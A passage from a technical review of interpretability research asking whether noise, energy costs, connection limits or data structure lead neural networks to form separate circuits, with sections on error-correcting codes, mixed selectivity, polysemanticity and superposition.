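Shai and colleagues then replaced tokens at random with probability ε, which makes a factored representation inaccurate. In a simpler case, suppose two hidden coins are equally likely to show heads or tails, and a message reports both results but is replaced by a random message half of the time. If the message reads "heads, heads", the probability that both coins show heads is 62.5 per cent. Each coin separately has a 75 per cent chance of showing heads, and multiplying these chances gives only 56 per cent. The coins are now correlated because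 the message was either true for both or random for both. A model that keeps only one belief per coin cannot represent this correlation.

Transformers trained on such sequences nevertheless compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the value of ε. They stayed near 10 dimensions when ε was small, but when it was larger they slowly added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factored representations. Another possibility is that the separate states of the five processes account for most of what can be predicted, and gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first. Either would explain early factoring without noise in the units.

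This noise is in the data, not the units, so separate circuits would have no errors to keep from spreading. More random tokens also eventually pushed the model away from a factored representation, which is the opposite of the effect in the noise proposal.

Separate directions also don't imply separate circuits. Each unit could still take part in several processes, as in the mixed copying network, and units in the next layer could combine the directions. Disabling the units or weights that serve one process would show whether the model can still predict the other four.

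Recurrent networks gave weaker results. Every model Shai and colleagues tested held information about all five processes. Small simple recurrent networks used about 10 dimensions, but in wider ones the boundary between used and unused dimensions blurred. The tendency to factor may therefore depend on the network's architecture and size as well as on the data.

### Transformers with few connections

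Limiting the number of connections can make circuits much smaller. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

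The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it has to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could perform it with all the others frozen at their average activation. At the same accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models that predicted the training text equally well. Freezing only the components in the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which showed that they were also necessary.

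The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another records which kind it is. An attention head then copies the kind to the end of the string. A circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so the researchers predicted that extra text would dilute the average and make the model fail on long lists. The model did fail on them, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

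A small circuit can still overlap with others. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. The others may serve different tasks or let in signals from elsewhere. Gao and colleagues report the size of each task's circuit, which does not show how much the circuits of different tasks overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But it notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

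Training also allowed only about a quarter of the sparse models' activations at each point to be non-zero, so the comparison with dense models does not isolate the effect of limiting connections. Within the sparse models, however, reducing the number of non-zero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening a model while keeping that number fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better.

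Penalizing connections also produced modules in simulated evolution, but it cannot explain separation in ordinary dense transformers, which are trained without such a constraint. Comparing sparse and dense models instead suggests that ordinary training leaves circuits much larger and harder to isolate than they could be. There may therefore be less separation to explain in ordinary networks than the evidence from sparse models suggests.

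### How to tell the causes apart

All these causes can favour separation in the same task. Qian and colleagues used independent inputs that cover every combination of values, so an energy cost should favour separation there too, and their plain penalty on squared activations did produce modules. A network with limited connections can also use a separated solution, because each output needs only one input. Finding four modules in this task is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause unless the experimenter controls that cause.

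The causes differ more in whether they encourage copies of a unit. Suppose a network replaces one unit with four, each with half the activation and half the outgoing weights of the original. Together they send the same signal, since 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. Whittington and colleagues point out that the energy penalty does not change either, because the squared activations and the squared weights each add up to their original values. The error from multiplicative noise falls to a quarter, because the four errors are independent and partly average out. Noise should therefore spread each factor over as many units as possible, whereas an energy penalty gives no reason to do so. A limit on connections should discourage copies, because four units need four times as many connections.

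Qian and colleagues' results hint at this difference, since they found inactive units under the plain activity penalty but not under the weighted-activity penalty.

A second test uses rotated inputs. In the six-factor task of Whittington and colleagues, a hidden unit needs connections from all six inputs to recover one factor. Six such units need 36 incoming and 36 outgoing connections, or 72 in total. Six units that copy the rotated inputs need only 6 incoming and 36 outgoing connections, or 42 in total. A limit on connections should therefore favour hidden units that mix the factors. A penalty on energy use should favour one factor per unit, and so should multiplicative noise if the units rely on biases.

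| Cause | Effect of replacing one unit with four weaker copies | Cheaper hidden units when the inputs are rotated | Effect of removing a corner from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative noise | Error falls to a quarter | One factor per unit | Mixed units become less noisy |
| Energy cost | None | One factor per unit | Mixed units become cheaper |
| Limit on connections | Four times as many connections | Copies of the rotated inputs | None |

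The predictions for noise and energy assume that units use biases to avoid negative activations. With paired units, neither noise nor energy necessarily favours separation. Removing a corner can distinguish these two causes from a limit on connections, but not from each other, because it reduces the bias that a mixed unit needs in both cases.

If the structure of the data works as Shai and colleagues propose, it determines which directions the network uses but not how those directions line up with the units. Its effect also depends on whether the factors are independent once the tokens are known. By contrast, an energy penalty can still separate dependent factors as long as every combination of their extreme values occurs. A dataset with strong correlations and all of these combinations would therefore test whether separation depends on the range of the data or on its statistical structure.

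To compare the causes directly, researchers could train the same ReLU network on the six-factor task with rotated inputs under four conditions: multiplicative noise, penalties on activity and weights, a limit on connections, and none of these. They would adjust the strength of each so that all the networks fit the task about equally well with the noise off. They would then count how many units respond to one factor and how many copies each factor has, and test which outputs get worse when they silence a group of units. If noise separates the factors and also fills the layer with copies, while the penalties separate them without copies, researchers could look for this difference in other networks to tell the two causes apart. Dorrell and colleagues list noise among the effects that their theory does not yet include.

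Even this would not show what happens in ordinary training. Large language models seldom have a penalty on activity, and removing that penalty alone stopped separation in Whittington and colleagues' single-layer networks. Of the causes compared here, only the structure of the data is always present. But structure that fixes only directions cannot explain why Han and colleagues found different groups of individual units for different kinds of task. Something else must align the directions with individual units. This is plausibly the activation function, since it acts on each unit separately, and Saha and colleagues' networks specialised much more with softplus units than with tanh units.

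The small transformers of Shai and colleagues would be good for testing the claim that noise explains separation, because researchers know the true factors and can train many copies with little compute. An experimenter could reduce sampling noise with larger batches and rounding errors with more precise arithmetic, then measure separation in directions and in units. If the separation stays the same as both kinds of noise shrink, noise does not maintain it.

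## Codes that resist noise by mixing or overlapping

Communication engineers often protect a message from noise by making each transmitted symbol depend on several parts of the message, so that a receiver can recover damaged symbols from the intact ones. The case for separate circuits assumes instead that a network survives errors best by keeping them from spreading. If neural networks can do what these codes do, noise may favour mixing, and there is no general link between noise and factorisation.

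### Two bits in five units

Suppose five on–off units have to hold two independent bits, a and b, and each unit flips with probability 1 per cent. The separated solution gives each bit its own units, for example three copies of a and two of b. If one copy of a flips, a majority vote still recovers a, but if one copy of b flips, the two copies disagree and a guess is wrong half the time.

A joint code stores a in two units, b in two more, and a ⊕ b (which is 1 if the bits differ) in the fifth. For a = 1 and b = 0, the units hold 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. If the second unit flips, they hold 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The copies of a now disagree, but both copies of b are 0 and the fifth unit is 1, which means the bits differ, so a must be 1. If a copy of b had flipped instead, b could be recovered from a and the fifth unit in the same way, so the fifth unit serves as a third copy of whichever bit has a flipped copy.

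The table gives the probability that at least one bit comes out wrong when an error-free decoder picks the most likely message.

| Units | Separate copies of a and b | Error | Joint code: copies of a, b and a ⊕ b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 0.0103 | 2, 2 and 1 | 0.0008 |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | 0.0006 | 3, 2 and 1 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 5 and 3 | 0.0003 | 3, 3 and 2 | 0.00003 |

The joint code makes about a thirteenth as many errors as the separate code with five units and a tenth as many with eight, though the two tie at six. The a ⊕ b unit depends on both bits, so a network can't have this protection and also separate the bits completely. McCourt and colleagues' networks evolved a distributed code for two ANDs in sequence, but not for two unrelated ANDs.

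### Mixed selectivity

Some neurons respond to one feature of a stimulus, such as its colour, whatever its shape. Others respond only to a combination of features, such as a red square, which neuroscientists call nonlinear mixed selectivity. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, calculated which kind of code makes fewer errors when neurons are noisy.

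In their model, a stimulus has K features with n possible values each, and a code of order O has one neuron for every combination of values from O different features. With two shapes and two colours, the pure code (O = 1) has neurons for square, triangle, red and blue. The mixed code (O = 2) has neurons for red square, red triangle, blue square and blue triangle. Each neuron receives independent additive noise, and a decoder picks the stimulus that best explains the noisy activity.

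Johnston and colleagues gave the codes the same number of neurons, the same noise and the same energy, which they define as the sum of the squared activities. A red square activates two neurons in the pure code but only one in the mixed code, so at equal energy that one neuron can be √2 times as active. In the pure code, half of the energy goes to the "square" neuron, which does not help to tell a red square from a blue one. In the mixed code, all of it helps. If Δ is the distance between the activity patterns of the two most similar stimuli and P is the energy, then

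Δ²/P = 2O/K

In the example, this ratio is 1 for the pure code and 2 for the mixed code. If the energy is 36 times the noise variance of a single neuron, the pure code misidentifies about 0.27 per cent of stimuli and the mixed code about 0.003 per cent.

For stimuli with more features and five values per feature, pure codes made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code when the noise was fairly weak. Two kinds of Poisson noise gave similar results. In a test with two features, the mixed code also did better when the decoder had to report only one, so its advantage does not depend on a task that combines features.

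The mixing has to be nonlinear, however. A rotation leaves all distances between activity patterns unchanged, so the sums and differences in the copying network give no such protection. Some mixing also does harm. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Orhan and Ma (2015) of neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. Under additive noise, the averaging made the individual stimuli harder to recover and reduced accuracy more than halving the neurons' gain did.

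Mixed codes also need many neurons. A pure code for three features with ten values each needs 30, while a fully mixed code needs 1,000. When Johnston and colleagues counted one unit of energy for each neuron's upkeep, a mixed code was better only if the total energy available exceeded a threshold. The threshold is 570 units in this example and never more than n²K² for K features with n values each.

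In a fully mixed code, a stimulus is equally likely to be mistaken for any other, so when an angle of 90 degrees is decoded wrongly, 180 is as likely a result as 100. If large errors count for more than small ones, pure codes and less mixed codes do better at low energy. When the noise is in the stimulus itself, mixed codes have no advantage if it shifts a feature only to a nearby value, and can be at a disadvantage if it shifts a feature further.

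The brain mixes features that are unrelated in a task. Johnston and colleagues reanalysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember the category of a moving pattern and, on some trials, make an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 neurons, 40 responded to one of the two features by itself, 31 responded to a combination of them, and some did both. These recordings do not show that noise is the reason for the mixing.

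### Storing a stimulus and computing with it

The model of Johnston and colleagues has only one noisy step. The encoder combines the features and the decoder compares the result with every possible stimulus, both without error. In a network with noise in every layer, noisy units have to do the encoding and the decoding.

The mixed code loses its advantage if the next layer reads it with a weighted sum. Suppose a unit distinguishes red from blue, and the noise in each neuron has variance σ². With the pure code, the unit subtracts the "blue" neuron from the "red" one, so the signal is 1 or −1 and the noise variance is 2σ². With the mixed code at the same energy, it adds the two red neurons and subtracts the two blue ones, so the signal is √2 or −√2 and the noise variance is 4σ². The squared signal divided by the noise variance is 1/(2σ²) in both cases.

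With ten shapes and ten colours, the same sum must include 20 mixed neurons, and the ratio falls to 1/(10σ²), one fifth of the pure code's ratio. An extra layer could first set all weakly active neurons to zero, but it would add its own noise.

Mixing also makes it harder to compute on independent parts. A function of colour alone has ten cases in the pure code but a hundred in the fully mixed code, one for each combination, and the network may never have seen some of these in training. Mixing is more useful when the task itself depends on combinations, because a neuron that responds to red squares has already computed one.

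The result therefore refutes the general claim that noise favours separation, at least for stored information. It doesn't show that a network computing four unrelated functions should mix them.

### Noise that specialises units and noise that makes them share

Experiments on trained networks have found that noise can push single units in either direction.

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, added Gaussian noise to images and trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units to restore the originals. They identified three effects of the noise on the average loss:

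- A ReLU unit whose summed input is far below zero outputs zero with or without noise, so noise favours units that are usually off.
- When a unit does switch on, it should go well past the threshold, so that noise rarely switches it off again.
- Two units with similar incoming weights pick up the same noise, and their errors add up. Noise therefore favours units that respond to different things.

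These effects go beyond Bishop's result that weak input noise acts as a penalty on derivatives. Bricken and colleagues note that training with that penalty does not make activity sparse.

In their main experiment, with 10,000 hidden units, stronger noise left fewer units active for any one image, although no unit was permanently off. When they trained on raw pixels, many units learned to detect edges or small spots, much as cells in the early visual system do. Activity stayed sparse after they removed the noise. They also trained small transformers with noise in front of each block's feedforward layer. With noise of standard deviation 3, the share of active units fell from 17 to 6 per cent in the first block and from 18 to 2 per cent in the second.

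Two details agree with the results on separation. Sigmoid and tanh units did not become sparse, and they also separated less under Qian and colleagues' penalty. When Bricken and colleagues added noise only before a deeper layer, the network enlarged the earlier weights until the noise hardly mattered, which is possible because the noise is additive.

The experiment shows that noise can make units selective, but not that it splits them into separate circuits. Many edge detectors must work together to restore an image, and the images have no known independent parts that could each have a circuit. The experiment also doesn't show how much information the units exchange.

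Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, report that noise in the units can instead make some units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. This happens when the random starting weights link two features most strongly to the same unit by chance, and training then strengthens both links.

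An earlier report on the same project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works out this mechanism with an L1 penalty on activity instead of noise. Its network reproduces n features, only one of which is active at a time, through m hidden units. The network has ReLU outputs and no biases, and uses the same weights to encode and decode. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature depends on one unit.

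Two features start with the same strongest unit with probability 1/m. In half of these cases the weights have opposite signs, and both features can keep using the unit. If "dog" sets it to 1 and "aeroplane" sets it to −1, the wrong output is always negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. The expected number of shared units is therefore about n²/(4m), which is 2.5 for n = 100 features and m = 1,000 units. The experiments matched this prediction fairly well.

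Additive noise could favour such sharing. Suppose "dog" is active and every hidden unit has noise with variance 0.01. If "aeroplane" has its own unit, that unit should be at zero, but noise pushes it above zero half the time and adds 0.005 to the average squared error. If the two features share a unit, the "aeroplane" output is close to −1 before the ReLU, which removes the noise. The total error is 0.015 with separate units and 0.010 with a shared one. A negative bias on the outputs would also suppress this noise, so the advantage of sharing depends partly on the network having no biases.

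It also depends on the features never being active together. If both were active, the shared unit's input would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the signal from both would be lost. A commenter on the report predicted that sharing would become much rarer if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together.

This may explain why the two experiments disagree. A photograph contains many edges and patches of colour at once, so a unit that responds the same way to two of them causes frequent errors. The experiments also added noise in different places, with Bricken and colleagues adding it mainly to the inputs. Both networks had spare units, so having enough units does not by itself prevent sharing.

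### Superposition and interference

Features can also share units because the network has too few. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, and the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that superposition depends on how often features are active. In one small network, every feature had its own unit when features were active at least half the time. When they were active somewhat less often, the three most important features kept their own units, and the next three shared two units in a kind of binary code.

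When features have overlapping directions, reading the value of one also picks up part of any other that is active. In a layer with m units, the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m, so if k other features of size 1 are active, this interference gives the reading an error with a variance of about k/m. With 10 other active features and 1,000 units, the error's standard deviation is about 0.1, the same as that of the additive noise in Qian and colleagues' main experiments.

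Like activity-dependent noise, interference grows with activity, but it depends on the activity of other features. It is also deterministic, so the same input always produces the same error. Averaging identical copies of a feature therefore can't remove it, but a circuit that has information about which other features are active could subtract it.

Superposition and error-correcting codes both mix information, but they have opposite effects on robustness. The code for two bits uses five units instead of two to protect against noise. Superposition uses fewer units but introduces errors. These errors are small when few features are active, but a deliberately chosen disturbance can make them add up. Shi, Li and colleagues describe a toy model in which vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

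### Computing in superposition

Networks can in principle also compute with overlapping features. Shi, Li and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes the AND of every pair of on-off inputs. Each ReLU unit adds up a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of a pair, the network averages all the units that receive both inputs. Other active inputs can wrongly switch these units on, but this is rare if few inputs are on at once.

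This construction computes each AND with many units, each of which also serves many other ANDs. Random damage to one unit would slightly disturb many answers without ruining any of them. Averaging therefore gives the computation some protection from noise without separate circuits.

Errors are harder to control in deeper networks because each layer passes its errors to the next. Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that round the values back towards 0 or 1. A second construction, by Adler and Shavit (2024), decodes and re-encodes its features exactly, so errors do not build up. Adler and Shavit also proved that the limit on computing features can be much lower than the limit on storing them. A layer of width m can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m, provided few are active at once, but for certain families of tasks, a network of fixed depth and precision can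 compute only about m² new features.

These designs do not show that training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions at once. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the advantage disappeared without that mixing.

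In a 2026 follow-up that Shi, Li and colleagues also describe, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on clean targets. With a squared loss, it computed only half of the 100 functions. It computed all of them, imperfectly, when the loss used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Each function used 5 to 7 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 functions. The loss alone can therefore determine whether a network shares units.

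### Does interference push circuits apart?

If interference acts like noise, it might favour separation, as noise in the units sometimes does. But complete separation needs at least one unit for each feature, and superposition occurs when there are fewer units than features. The network then has to drop some features or let some overlap.

*A tale of three theories*, a post from January 2026, shows overlap in a trained network. The network was trained to remove weak Gaussian noise from a long list of features, two or three of which were 1 and the rest 0. When the hidden layer had more units than features, each unit handled at most one feature, and the weights converged to five values. With 3,072 features and only 1,024 units, each unit handled a seemingly random set of features.

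The post attributes this to frustration, the physics term for when a system's constraints cannot all be satisfied at once. The loss would be lower if every pair of features had perpendicular directions, but the space has too few dimensions for that. No orderly arrangement is much better than a random one, and the network settles into one of a vast number of irregular solutions. The overlaps between features then differ from pair to pair and disturb the exact weights, much like fixed noise.

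According to the post, noise of this kind may make structures at different scales more independent, which would help interpretability. This independence differs from factorisation, because the coarse pattern of which features a unit serves could be understood apart from the exact weights even while every unit serves several features. The shortage of units in this experiment did not produce separate groups, but the task also gave the network no reason to form them, since all features were alike and any two could occur together.

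Interference could still lead a network to separate some groups of features. Overlap between two features does more harm the more often they are active together, and none if they never are. A network with too few units should therefore let features share units if they are rarely active together, and give separate units to features it uses at the same time. Han and colleagues rely on this argument to explain the separate groups of units in language models.

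### When each argument applies

| Condition | Favours separate circuits | Favours shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Enough for every part | Fewer units than features |
| Parts of the task | Independent and often active together | Combined by the task, or seldom active together |
| Noise | Grows with activity, in units that rely on biases | Many kinds, if a reliable decoder reads all the units |
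| What the network does | Computes through many noisy steps | Stores or transmits information |

No single row determines which code is better. If the decoder is reliable, a joint code is better than separate copies even when the two bits are independent and there are spare units. Mixed units can also be more efficient if one combination of values is missing from the data.

The four-function task of Qian and colleagues, in which the inputs are almost never zero, meets every condition for separation. Changing these conditions one at a time would show which ones the result depends on. For example, researchers could keep the noise the same and either set each input to zero in most examples or narrow the hidden layers until four complete pathways no longer fit.
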